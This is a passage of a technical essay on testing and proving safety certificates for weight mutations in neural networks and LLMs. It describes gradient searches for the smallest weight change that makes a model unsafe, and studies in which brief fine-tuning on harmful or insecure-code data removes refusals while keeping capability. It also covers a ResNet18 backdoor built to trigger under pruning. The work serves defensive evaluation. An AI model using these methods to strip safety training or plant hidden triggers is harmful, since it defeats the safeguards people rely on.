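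This does not prove that the robot's ball contains an unsafe mutation. The robot's path has many parts, so random probes may come closer to the worst case than they do for a single number. For a similar controller, the mathematically derived constant is about 13 times the sampled one, but the derivation may overestimate the true value. The only false acceptances in Scrivens's ball experiments were six in 400 checks on the robot arm. They occurred when an optimiser chose the mutations, which is consistent with the geometry, although Scrivens's other optimiser runs produced no false acceptances.

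### The GPT-2 test

In the GPT-2 experiment, Scrivens changed only the LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model. The margin below the perplexity limit of 32.6 was 16.31. Scrivens probed 100 random directions at seven sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the length of the adapters' weight vector, and multiplied the largest slope by 5 to get L = 0.168. All 50 random mutations inside the resulting ball were safe, and the lowest remaining margin was 16.26.

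The paper gives the radius as "r = m/L = 2.53", but the margin m is 16.31 and the Lipschitz constant L is 0.168, so m/L is about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the weight vector, "for meaningful demonstration". The margin and the Lipschitz constant therefore did not affect the final radius, and the gate would have accepted the same mutations even if L had been 38 times larger.

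Such a cap is well justified, although Scrivens does not give the reason. The largest probes had size 2.53, so they provide no evidence for the estimate beyond that distance. A radius of 97 would be about 19 times the length of the adapters' whole weight vector.

Scrivens also tested 100 mutations outside the capped ball and found eight unsafe, all at more than 1.5 times its radius. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the boundary is meaningful. But if L = 0.168 were a true Lipschitz constant for the wider region, every mutation smaller than 97 would be safe. Unless all eight were at least 38 times the capped radius, they show that 0.168 is too low outside the cap.

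The lowest margin inside the ball was within 0.3% of the full margin, which Scrivens takes as confirmation that the Lipschitz bound is "tight". A bound is usually called tight when something comes close to reaching it. With L = 0.168, the bound allows a mutation of size 2.53 to change perplexity by up to 0.425, but the largest harmful change in the test was about 0.05, roughly an eighth of that. The nearly unchanged margin is better evidence that the test was weak, since random mutations hardly affected the measured quantity. The result does show that GPT-2 tolerates considerable random noise in its adapters, which would matter to someone worried about faulty hardware.

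For the worst mutation, the linear calculation multiplies L by 28, to about 4.7. At a distance of 2.53, perplexity would then rise by about 12, to 28, and the model would stay safe. But perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss, and the loss may be closer to linear than perplexity is. If the loss rises linearly instead, the same starting slope in perplexity leads to a value of about 34, which is unsafe. Both assumptions are reasonable, and 50 random mutations don't help to choose between them. A search along the gradient would be far more informative.

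### What a run of safe trials proves

Random tests do prove something. If a share p of a distribution's mutations is unsafe, the chance that n independent draws are all safe is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The robot's 1.5% comes from this calculation. For GPT-2's 50 mutations, the limit is 5.8%. Testing 3,000 mutations without a failure would lower the limit to 0.1%.

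The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the draws, including their sizes. About 91% of noise drawn uniformly from a 240-dimensional ball falls in the outermost 1% of the radius. Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation may stay near the centre, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the other. The engineer also has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every failure. Someone who adjusts the radius until a test succeeds can't use the formula on that same test.

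The limit never reaches zero, however large n becomes, and the unsafe share may be far too small for random trials to detect. In the linear version of the robot's case, that share is below one in a trillion. Lowering the limit to one in a trillion would take about three trillion trials, or nearly 40,000 years at 410 milliseconds each. An optimiser that follows the gradient might reach the same unsafe region in only a few steps.

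Random noise can support a worst-case guarantee if developers build it into the running model and prove a property of the averaged output. This differs from testing a fixed model with random mutations.

### The CLEVER score and Goodfellow's objection

Researchers had a similar argument in 2018 about changes to inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates how far an attacker must move an image before a classifier changes its label. It is calculated much like the radius of a weight certificate:

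1. Measure the margin, which is the gap between the classifier's score for its chosen label and its score for a rival label.
2. Pick random points around the image and compute the length of the gradient of that gap at each one.
3. Take the largest value from each of 500 batches of 1,024 points, and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maximums that have an upper limit.
4. Use the fitted upper limit as L, and divide the margin by it. If the result exceeds the radius of the sampled region, report that radius instead.

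The last step includes a cap because the estimated constant might not apply to larger changes, according to the documentation of the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018).

CLEVER samples random points but uses the full gradient at each one, so it avoids the √d gap. Weng and colleagues compared it with an older method that measures slopes between pairs of random points, much as Scrivens's random probes do. On one network for small colour images with 3,072 input values, the older method estimated that an attacker would need an average change of 2.195 to reach the easiest rival label. An actual attack needed 0.188. CLEVER's estimate was 0.123, about one-eighteenth of the older method's. The geometry predicts a gap of roughly this size, because √3,072 is about 55 and the largest of many random slopes is a few times the typical one, which reduces the gap.

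CLEVER could still overestimate robustness. On a simpler network for the same images, its average score for the easiest rival label was 0.599, while the attack succeeded at 0.262. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the size of a successful attack on up to 25% of the images, depending on the target label, though Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small. This may be acceptable for ranking networks, but a certificate that fails on up to a quarter of its cases is not sound.

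Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds every input to one of 255 levels before an ordinary network processes it. The network still works, and an attacker can still fool it, but its output now changes only in jumps. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random points almost never hit, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. A step function like this has no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't cover it, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp gives it a Lipschitz constant without fixing the error. Goodfellow added that numerical rounding can cause the same failure by accident, with no warning to the user.

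Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they had designed the score for developers who know how their network works and can ignore the rounding step when they compute gradients. They tried this on a large image classifier whose inputs they reduced from 8 bits per colour to 3. The average score for the easiest rival label fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust.

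The reply resolves the counterexample, provided the developer knows where the staircase is and rounding barely changes the input. The general objection remains, because the corrected score is still an estimate. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* likewise describes CLEVER as estimating a local Lipschitz constant by sampling.

For weight certificates, the pass rate is a step function of the weights, so its slope is zero between steps even when no one has tried to hide the gradient. If the measured slope is zero at every random probe, no safety factor can correct the estimate, because any multiple of zero is zero.

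## Search for the most harmful mutation

An adversarial search uses an optimiser to look inside the certified region for a mutation that makes the model fail the safety test. One such mutation refutes the strong claim. Random draws almost never land near the worst direction in a large model, but an optimiser can follow the gradient towards it.

The method comes from attacks on inputs. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes two of them. The fast gradient sign method changes an image in one step of the full permitted size. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and moves the image back into the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. Both methods also work on weights, because backpropagation computes the gradient for weights as easily as for inputs.

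### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of harm that changes smoothly with the weights.
2. Start from a small random mutation Δ inside the allowed region.
3. Compute the gradient of the harm with respect to the weights, and move Δ a short distance along it.
4. If Δ is now longer than the radius r, shrink it back to length r. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the harm stops rising. Then restart from several other points and keep the worst results.
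6. Run the real safety test on those results.

Each round replaces Δ with P(Δ + ηg/‖g‖), where g is the gradient, η is the step length and P is the projection.

The three-weight model f = w₁(w₂ − w₃) is small enough to work through by hand. It starts at (1, 3, 1), where f = 2, and becomes unsafe when f reaches 3. The table shows a search that allows mutations up to a size of 0.4 and takes steps of 0.2. The search can start at the centre because the gradient isn't zero there.

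| Step | Mutation | Size | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.163, 0.082, −0.082) | 0.20 | 2.517 |
| 2 | (0.322, 0.167, −0.167) | 0.40 | 3.087 |
| 3 | (0.319, 0.171, −0.171) | 0.40 | 3.088 |

The third step took the mutation to a size of 0.60, and the projection shrank it back to 0.40. More steps hardly change f, so the search has converged.

To find the smallest harmful mutation, an engineer repeats the search in smaller and smaller balls until it no longer reaches 3. In this example, the search last succeeds at a distance of 0.370, with weights near (1.29, 3.16, 0.84). This is well inside the radius of 0.5 certified by testing one weight at a time, so that certificate is wrong.

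A single step of the same length narrowly fails because the best direction turns slightly as the weights change. Moving 0.3703 along the initial gradient gives f = 2.998. A one-step search is still useful when speed matters more than accuracy. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) uses one during training to simulate harmful fine-tuning. It takes a step of fixed length along the harmful gradient, measures the gradient again, and trains the model so that such a step achieves less. There is time for more steps when testing a certificate.

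### Fitting the search to the certificate

The natural measure of harm for the robot is the gap between its path and an obstacle, and the goal of the search is to close that gap. The smallest gap over all journeys is hard to track because the nearest obstacle can change from one step to the next. Targeting one obstacle on one journey at a time is simpler. With three obstacles and 100 journeys, there are 300 such targets, and the search can start with those that have the narrowest gaps.

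This would take little computing time. Scrivens already estimated the gradient of the robot's performance by changing the weights slightly and rerunning the simulation, and the same method works for a gap. Changing each of the 240 weights in turn takes 241 runs, including one with the original weights, or about 99 seconds at 410 milliseconds per run. Twenty steps from each of five starting points would take under three hours for one target.

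For a language model, the search can reduce the log-probability gap between an acceptable reply and a harmful one, and use the pass rate only in the final test.

The projection must keep Δ within the set of mutations the certificate covers. If the certificate limits the largest change to any one weight, the projection clips each entry of Δ separately. If some weights must stay fixed, it sets their entries to zero. *RoMA* (2021), which trains models to withstand changes to their weights, limits the change in each layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's L2 norm. If that fraction is r divided by the L2 norm of the whole weight vector, every permitted mutation lies inside a ball of radius r. Finding an unsafe mutation under this limit refutes a certificate for the ball, but the search misses mutations that put most of the change into one layer.

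The random starting points matter because gradient ascent can get stuck. At a point where the gradient is zero, it doesn't move, even if harm rises in some direction nearby. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025), which searches over inputs, adds a small perturbation when the gradient becomes too small. Restarts also help when the search reaches a local peak but a higher one lies elsewhere in the ball. Neither perturbations nor restarts guarantee that the search finds the highest peak.

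### Power iteration for the worst local direction

The gradient gives the worst direction for a very small mutation only when harm is a single number. For a quantity with several parts, such as the output scores of a ten-label classifier, the worst direction is the one with the largest effect per unit of mutation size. That effect is σ_max, the largest singular value of the Jacobian J. Building and analysing J takes a lot of computation for a network with millions of weights.

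Power iteration estimates σ_max without building J. Evans and Tanner use this version:

1. Pick a random direction v of length 1 in the space of weights.
2. Run the model with weights θ + εv and θ − εv, subtract the outputs and divide by 2ε. The result, u, is approximately Jv, the rate at which the outputs change along v.
3. Use backpropagation to find the direction in weight space that moves the outputs fastest along u. This is Jᵀu.
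4. Rescale that direction to length 1, use it as the new v, and return to step 2.

The length of u estimates σ_max. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part along the top direction grows fastest. Suppose a model has 240 weights and its largest singular value is twice the next largest. A random start typically has only about a fifteenth of its length along the top direction, but ten rounds increase that part relative to each of the others by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million.

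Evans and Tanner found that about ten rounds with ε near 0.001 gave stable estimates. On ResNet18, an image classifier, estimates from different random starts varied by less than 0.2%. Each round needs three runs of the model and one backward pass, so the whole estimate takes about as much compute as a few dozen ordinary runs.

Power iteration estimates σ_max much better than taking the largest of 100 random probes, but its estimate can still be too low. No direction of length 1 can move the outputs by more than σ_max per unit, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, apart from small numerical errors. σ_max also describes sensitivity only very close to θ, and the model may be more sensitive further out. An engineer can start the full search from the resulting direction v, trying both v and −v because the method doesn't show which is harmful.

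### Random, fine-tuned and worst-case directions in language models

Researchers have compared these kinds of mutation directly in language models. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and measured how often each model complied with 80 harmful requests. They introduced the idea of a "safety basin" because every model stayed about as safe as the original within some distance, then abruptly lost its safety.

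Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, which averages safety over a range of distances. They averaged over three random directions, after finding that eight gave almost the same result. This agreement is weak evidence about the worst direction, since nearly all random directions miss it.

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) searched for the most harmful direction. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Along random directions, the scores stayed the same within a basin and then collapsed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed perfect up to noise of 0.001 per weight. The coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.80 at 0.003 and zero at 0.006.

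They then used an optimiser to choose the direction and projected it to the same length as the random ones. All scores on all three models collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. The basin that looks wide in random directions is therefore very narrow in at least one direction. The plots don't show how narrow, since every curve had already reached its worst value at the first point.

Fine-tuning usually fell between these extremes, depending on the data. Chen and colleagues rescaled the change from each fine-tuning run to the same length as the random mutations and followed its direction from Qwen2.5-7B:

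- The direction towards the developer's own long-context version behaved much like a random one.
- Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions gave a narrower and steeper basin.
- After a short run on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly along the direction of the change, but the other scores held up.

The last result is more worrying than the result for the optimised direction. A mutation that removes only the refusals leaves a capable model that will assist with harmful requests, while a model that has lost every ability is unlikely to help anyone do harm. A search should therefore measure the harm that the certificate is meant to exclude, because a search for general damage may first find mutations that make the model produce gibberish.

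A harmful direction can also come from data that contains no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues followed the gradients from two sets of coding examples, one with secure code and the other with hidden security flaws. The model kept its general knowledge over a similar distance in both directions, but it lost safety much sooner in the insecure-code direction. This fits an earlier finding that fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

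### Why a wide basin can contain unsafe models

Chen and colleagues supported their picture with a statistical test of Qwen2.5-7B. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions form a strict basin at noise of 0.01, meaning that the safety score doesn't change at all. However, the appendix describes sampling this kind of basin only up to 0.003, and elsewhere they report an unchanged safety score only up to 0.001. These inconsistent noise levels leave the width of the basin uncertain, but the logic of the test is the same at any of them.

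The result only limits the share of harmful directions to at most 10%, so a ruinous direction could still exist. The harmful share could be far smaller than 10% without being zero. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, fewer than one direction in 10^470,000,000 lies within 60 degrees of any chosen direction. The test's 100,000 samples could not have ruled out a harmful region that small, even if all of them had been safe.

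Distances between real models support the same point. The table lists some that Chen and colleagues measured from Qwen2.5-7B, their name for the instruction-tuned version.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| Developer's long-context version | 152 |
| Base model, before instruction and safety training | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions, two settings | 0.25 and 3.14 |
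| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 |

A ball with the radius of the random basin, 251, would contain the base model, which a safety certificate should not cover because it predates the safety training. The run on harmful data moved the weights less than a three-thousandth of that radius, so a gate that measured only distance would have accepted it. Chen and colleagues derive a worst-case guarantee from their basins, but it covers a much smaller region and applies to a model that runs with random noise in its weights.

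The flat basin also depends on the scoring method. Scoring models by the likelihood of their answers, instead of as right or wrong, produced a smooth landscape with no flat floor. Confidence in the safe answer can therefore fall steadily inside the basin before any answer changes. An adversarial search that uses log-probabilities can follow that decline.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found a basin that is wider in some directions than in others. They defined the alignment direction as a model's weights after alignment training minus its weights before. Llama-2-7B stayed safe when its weights moved far along this direction, but a short move in the direction of harmful fine-tuning made it unsafe. The basin must also end somewhere along the alignment direction, because moving back far enough gives the unaligned model.

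The paper attributes the danger to directions perpendicular to the alignment direction. The cosine of the angle between the harmful and alignment directions averaged 0.0006, so they were almost perpendicular. But random directions were also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0085, and random changes were much less harmful. Being perpendicular therefore can't explain the harm by itself.

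Their defence penalises all movement perpendicular to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. Across training sets with different amounts of harmful data, it reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, with no loss of accuracy on the intended task. The defence may work for a simpler reason than the one they give, since penalising every direction except one keeps the model close to where it started.

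Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report that simple random noise in the weights can substantially weaken safety training. This is consistent with a safety basin, because enough noise will move a model out of its basin, and some models have narrower basins than others. Chen and colleagues found that Mistral's basin was much smaller than those of Llama and Qwen. Liu and colleagues make models more robust by training them further on their behaviour under random perturbations. This improves average behaviour under noise but does not guarantee safety in the worst case, so the resulting model still needs an adversarial search.

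### The smallest harmful change to one layer

A search finds harmful mutations without showing whether smaller ones exist. For changes to a single layer, Evans and Tanner derived a formula for the smallest mutation that produces a chosen output.

Let W be the layer's weight matrix and z its input vector, so the layer produces Wz. The later layers turn Wz into the model's output.

1. Choose the output you want, and work backwards through the later layers to find what this layer would have to produce. Let q be the difference between that and Wz.
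2. The change to the layer, ΔW, must then satisfy ΔW z = q.
3. A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than the matrix's own length, so ‖q‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖z‖. The change therefore has a length of at least ‖q‖/‖z‖.
4. The matrix ΔW = qzᵀ/‖z‖² satisfies the equation and has exactly this length, so it is the smallest solution.

Suppose z = (3, 4) and the mutation has to raise the layer's first output by 1 without changing the second. The smallest such mutation adds 0.12 and 0.16 to the two weights that feed the first output, which raises it by 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1. Since ‖z‖ = 5, the mutation has length 1/‖z‖ = 0.2. Layers with large inputs are easier to attack because each unit of weight change has more effect on the output.

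When the outputs for several inputs must change at once, a matrix Z whose columns are the inputs to the layer replaces z, and a matrix Q of the required changes replaces q. The formula becomes ΔW = QZ⁺, where Z⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Z, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If no ΔW can make all the changes exactly, the formula gives the closest fit.

Step 1 requires the later layers to be invertible near the current point, but they often are not. With ReLU units, for example, many different inputs can lead to the same output. Evans and Tanner note that choosing one of these inputs still gives a working mutation, though it may not be the smallest. For the language model Phi-2, they replaced the later layers with a linear approximation and found that later layers were more sensitive than earlier ones. They describe this version as a tool for sensitivity analysis and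 do not claim that it certifies anything.

### Comparing the formula with a search

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. They chose an output in which the runner-up class just beats the correct one, and calculated the smallest change to each layer that would produce it. Then they used an optimiser to search for a mutation that would make the runner-up win, with a penalty on the size of the change. The table gives the size of the final mutation for three penalty strengths.

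| Layer | Formula | Penalty 1 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 (failed) | 0.022 (failed) |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 (failed) | 0.074 (failed) |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 (failed) | 0.087 (failed) |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 | 0.090 (failed) |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 | 0.091 (failed) |

With the middle setting, the optimiser succeeded in layer 4 with a mutation of 0.110, within 6% of the formula's 0.104, but it failed in the first three layers. With the strongest penalty, every search failed because the optimiser kept the changes too small. Someone who tried only that setting might have concluded that the network was robust, although the formula gives a harmful mutation for every layer.

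The weakest penalty always changed the class, but in layer 2 it produced a mutation more than three times the necessary size. A sensible search tries several penalties, or uses a fixed radius with a projection and then reduces the radius.

No successful search in this experiment found a smaller harmful mutation than the formula gives, but the formula doesn't rule one out. It gives the minimum change for one target output, and many other outputs would also make the model choose the wrong class. In the last layer, the chosen target requires the smallest change that makes another class tie with the correct one. In earlier layers, the rest of the network may make some other wrong output reachable with a smaller change. The formula therefore shows that a harmful mutation of size 0.104 exists in layer 4, but it doesn't prove that every smaller change to that layer is safe.

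Changing several layers together can further reduce the size of the mutation needed, so a certificate for the whole model requires a search over all its layers. Evans and Tanner prove that allowing more layers to change never increases the minimum, because the optimiser can always leave the extra layers unchanged. In a ten-layer linear network, the change they needed shrank as they let more layers change. In the three-weight model, reaching f = 3 takes a mutation of 0.5 if only w₁ may change, 0.707 if only w₂ and w₃ may change, and 0.370 if all three may change.

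### What a hit or a miss proves

A hit refutes the strong claim, no matter how unlikely the mutation is or how much computing the search used. Before announcing a refutation, an engineer should check the mutation against all six blanks in the written claim. The engineer should check its size especially carefully, because rounding the new weights for storage may push the mutation over the limit.

The safety test can be misleading. Peng and colleagues counted a request as refused if the reply contained certain keywords. One unaligned model sometimes repeated its instructions, which contained such words, and the test recorded a refusal. A keyword test can also count gibberish as harmful because it contains none of the keywords. If the certificate names such a test, a mutation that produces gibberish refutes the certificate as written, but the more useful lesson may be that the developers need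 a better test.

A failed search proves nothing by itself. There may be no harmful mutation in the region, or the optimiser may have missed it. Several signs point to a weak search:

- It still fails when the engineer allows mutations many times larger than the radius. Almost any model breaks if its weights change enough, so the fault probably lies in the search.
- Random noise of the same size does as much harm as the optimised mutation.
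- Harm is still rising when the search stops, or different starting points give very different results.
- The worst result in a large ball is less harmful than the worst result in a smaller ball inside it. This is impossible for the true maximum.
- The gradient is zero or nearly zero from the start, perhaps because the search is using a pass rate or the model rounds its numbers.

When the single-layer formula applies, it also provides a check on the search. It gives a mutation known to cause harm, so a search over all layers should find one at least as small. If the search doesn't, the engineer needs to improve it before drawing any conclusion from its failures to find a harmful mutation.

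### The bracket around the true safe distance

Every safe model that has some unsafe mutation has a true safe distance, which is the distance to the nearest one. A proof can show that this distance is at least some value. A search can show that it is at most the size of the smallest harmful mutation found. Together they form a bracket:

proved safe radius ≤ true safe distance ≤ smallest harmful mutation found.

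For the three-weight model, the smallest harmful mutation has a size between 0.3689 and 0.3703. A mutation (a, b, c) changes f by 2a + b − c + a(b − c). If the mutation has size s, the first three terms add up to at most √6 × s, and the last is at most s²/√2. The total stays below the margin of 1 for every s up to 0.3689, so all mutations of that size or less are safe. The upper bound is the size of a harmful mutation found by the search.

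Brackets for real networks are usually wider. Evans and Tanner compared the mutations their optimiser found with a lower limit from a theorem based on Lipschitz constants. No mutation was smaller than the limit. The mutation sizes and the limit followed a similar pattern from layer to layer, but a gap remained between them.

The available figures give only a rough bracket for the robot. Scrivens derived a radius of 0.0021 for one controller with 240 weights. For similar controllers, about 81% of random mutations with a typical size of 0.155 were unsafe. If both figures applied to the same controller, the bracket would run from 0.0021 to about 0.155, a factor of more than 70. The radius of 0.0262 that Scrivens estimated for the first controller falls within this range, so these figures neither prove nor refute it. An adversarial search might lower the upper end, and if it found an unsafe mutation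 smaller than 0.0262, the estimated radius would be wrong.

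## Bound the effect of every mutation with a Lipschitz constant

Trial mutations can't prove the value of L that the strong claim needs, so an engineer has to derive it from the network's equations. The derivation must cover the whole region, since a model can become more sensitive as its weights move away from the centre.

### The slope at the centre is not enough

In the three-weight model f = w₁(w₂ − w₃), whose margin is 1, the gradient at the centre is (2, 1, −1). Its length is √6 ≈ 2.449, and using this as L gives a radius of 1/2.449 ≈ 0.408. But the adversarial search found an unsafe mutation of size 0.370, so this radius is too large.

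The gradient is exact, so measuring it more carefully wouldn't help. The slope increases toward the unsafe model. At the unsafe weights, near (1.29, 3.16, 0.84), the gradient's length is about 2.95.

A valid radius takes four steps:

1. A mutation (a, b, c) changes the gradient from (2, 1, −1) to (2 + b − c, 1 + a, −1 − a). The difference between the two is (b − c, a, −a).
2. The squared length of that difference is (b − c)² + 2a². Since (b − c)² is at most 2b² + 2c², the total is at most 2(a² + b² + c²). The gradient therefore changes by at most √2 times the size of the mutation.
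3. Within a ball of radius R, the gradient is never longer than √6 + √2R. A straight line from the centre to any model in the ball stays inside the ball, and f can't change faster along that line than the steepest slope in the ball. So L = √6 + √2R is a Lipschitz constant for the ball.
4. Every mutation smaller than R is safe if R × (√6 + √2R) is at most 1. The largest such R is 0.341.

The certified radius and L depend on each other. For harder models, an engineer can pick a trial radius R, bound L over the ball of that radius, and certify the smaller of R and m/L. In this example, a trial radius of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.317, and a trial radius of 0.3 gives 0.3. Both certified radii are valid, though smaller than they need to be.

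The earlier proof for this model reached 0.3689 because it added up the slope along the way. Using a single Lipschitz constant means applying the steepest slope to the whole distance, which reduces the radius by about 8% here.

### A margin theorem for classifiers

Evans and Tanner proved a version of the ball rule for classifiers. The margin γ is the correct label's score minus its best rival's, and L limits how far the whole vector of scores moves per unit of weight change. According to the theorem, a mutation can change the chosen label only if

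γ ≤ √2 × L × ‖Δ‖.

The certified radius is therefore γ/(√2L). The proof is short:

1. For a rival to overtake the correct label, the gap between their scores must shrink by γ.
2. The most efficient way to shrink it is to lower one score and raise the other by the same amount q. The gap then shrinks by 2q while the vector of scores moves by √2q. The gap can therefore change by at most √2 times the distance the vector moves.
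3. The vector moves by at most L‖Δ‖, so the gap changes by at most √2L‖Δ‖.

If only the final layer may change, this bound is exact. The scores are then the layer's weights times its input z, so L equals ‖z‖ at every distance from the centre. If z = (3, 4) and the margin is 1, then L = 5 and the certified radius is 1/(5√2), or about 0.141. A mutation of exactly that size can produce a tie by adding (0.06, 0.08) to the rival's weights and subtracting it from the correct label's, which raises the rival's score by 0.5 and lowers the correct label's score by 0.5.

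When several layers change together, their weights multiply each other, as in the three-weight model. The slope then varies across the ball, so an engineer has to bound it everywhere in the ball.

### The pruning example

Evans and Tanner applied their theorem to pruning, which shrinks a network by setting its smallest weights to zero. They trained ResNet18 with a backdoor meant to stay hidden until someone pruned the network. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated L was about 564, which gives a radius of 0.0032.

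| Weights pruned | Size of mutation | Largest change in margin under the bound | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 0.0168 (as printed) | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10%, the bound allows a change of only 1.61, so the label can't change if L is correct. From 11%, the bound allows the label to change, and the first label change appears at 17%.

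The size in the 11% row looks like a misprint. Multiplying it by √2 and L gives 13.4 instead of 5.40. The printed size is also larger than the size at 12%, even though pruning more weights can only make the mutation larger. A size of 0.0068 would fit both checks. Both numbers are well above 0.0032, so the conclusion is the same with either one.

The method of estimating L matters more. Evans and Tanner used power iteration, which measures the slope at one set of weights, so the threshold is a prediction that has not yet been proven. They describe it as provable under their assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that the estimated L applies throughout the ball. For the 10% row, L could rise to about 900, or 1.6 times the estimate, before the guarantee failed. A proof that L stays below 900 for all mutations up to size 0.0020 would establish the guarantee for that row.

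The thresholds of 11% and 17% correspond to very different distances. The mutation that changed the label was about 29 times the certified radius. The bound isn't necessarily loose by that factor, because a mutation aimed at this image might change the label much closer to the centre.

The threshold also applies to only one image and one trained network. When Evans and Tanner repeated the training, pruning 10% of the weights activated the backdoor on an average of 41% of triggered images, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. Evidently, the backdoor worked at that pruning level in some repeats and failed in others.

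### Bounds that follow a change through the layers

Earlier researchers derived bounds directly from the weights. Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), calculated regions of parameter space in which a network's prediction cannot change. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, followed the effect of a mutation from layer to layer. If every weight in one layer may change by up to ε, their argument runs as follows:

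1. Each unit in that layer shifts by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs.
2. The activation function doesn't enlarge the shift. Each later layer multiplies the largest shift by at most the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one of its units.
3. At the output, the gap between two labels shifts by at most the remaining shift times the sum of the absolute differences between the two labels' weights.

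The bound therefore contains a product with one factor for each later layer, and in a deep network this product can become enormous.

Their bound for changing all layers at once is wrong as printed. It raises every weight to its highest allowed value and treats the resulting activations as the largest possible. But if a later weight is negative, raising the activation it multiplies lowers the result.

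A small ReLU network is a counterexample. Its input is 1, and its first layer has two units, each with weight 1. Its second layer has one unit, with weights 1 and −1, and the final weights for two labels are both 0. If every weight may change by up to 0.1, the formula limits the gap between the labels to 0.044. But changing the first-layer weights to 1.1 and 0.9, the second-layer weights to 1.1 and −0.9, and the final weights to 0.1 and −0.1 produces a gap of 0.2 × (1.21 − 0.81) = 0.08.

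The single-layer bound doesn't have this fault. Interval arithmetic avoids it for several layers by tracking the lowest and highest value of each activation.

The formula was still useful in training. Tsai and colleagues added it to the training loss of a network that reads handwritten digits, together with a penalty on large weights. They then attacked the weights with a 200-step gradient search. The best network's accuracy, averaged over attacks of different sizes, was about twice that of an ordinary one.

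Proven bounds for weight changes remain rare. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proves one that covers several modern designs, including ResNets. It measures changes along whole paths through the network, so rescaling a unit's incoming and outgoing weights doesn't affect it. Under this measure, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) from the earlier example count as the same network.

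### Two bounds for the robot's controller

The robot's controller is harder to analyse because it runs in a loop. Its output moves the robot, and the new position changes its next input, so small differences can build up over a journey. Scrivens calculated L in two ways for a controller with 240 weights.

The first calculation uses Gronwall's inequality, a standard result about systems that change over time. Suppose the gap between two systems starts at zero and grows at a rate of at most a times the gap, plus b. After time T, the gap is then at most b × T × exp(aT). Scrivens's version is

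‖u(θ + Δ) − u(θ)‖ ≤ ‖W_out‖ × exp(‖W_rec‖ × T) × T × ‖Δ‖,

where u is the controller's output, W_out holds the weights that produce it, and W_rec holds the weights that connect the controller's units to one another. This gives L = 3,227, or 378 times the sampled value. The exponential makes the bound very sensitive to the length of the journey. If ‖W_rec‖ is 1, going from 4 to 8 seconds raises the exponential from about 55 to about 2,981.

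The printed formula has gaps, so even this cautious constant may not be safe. The formula bounds the controller's output, but the margin concerns the robot's path, and Scrivens doesn't show how to get from one to the other. The formula also omits the direct effect of changing the output weights. If W_out were zero, it would give L = 0 and an unlimited radius, even though raising an output weight could set the robot moving. A fuller derivation could add the missing terms.

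The second calculation follows the robot's actual journey and gives a much smaller L of 112. Let Sⱼ(t) be the rate at which the system's state at time t changes with weight j. This sensitivity obeys

dSⱼ/dt = A(t)Sⱼ + eⱼ(t),

where A(t) describes how a difference in state grows or shrinks, and eⱼ(t) is the direct effect of the weight. Scrivens solves the equation along the verified controller's own trajectory.

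The result describes the slope at the centre, so it has the same weakness as the √6 in the three-weight model. A system with one weight shows how the method can fail. Its position p starts at 1 and obeys dp/dt = wp. The verified weight is w = 0, and the system is unsafe if p reaches 2 within 4 seconds.

1. With w = 0, the position stays at 1, so the margin is 1.
2. Along this trajectory the sensitivity obeys dS/dt = 1 and reaches 4 after 4 seconds. That gives L = 4 and a radius of 0.25.
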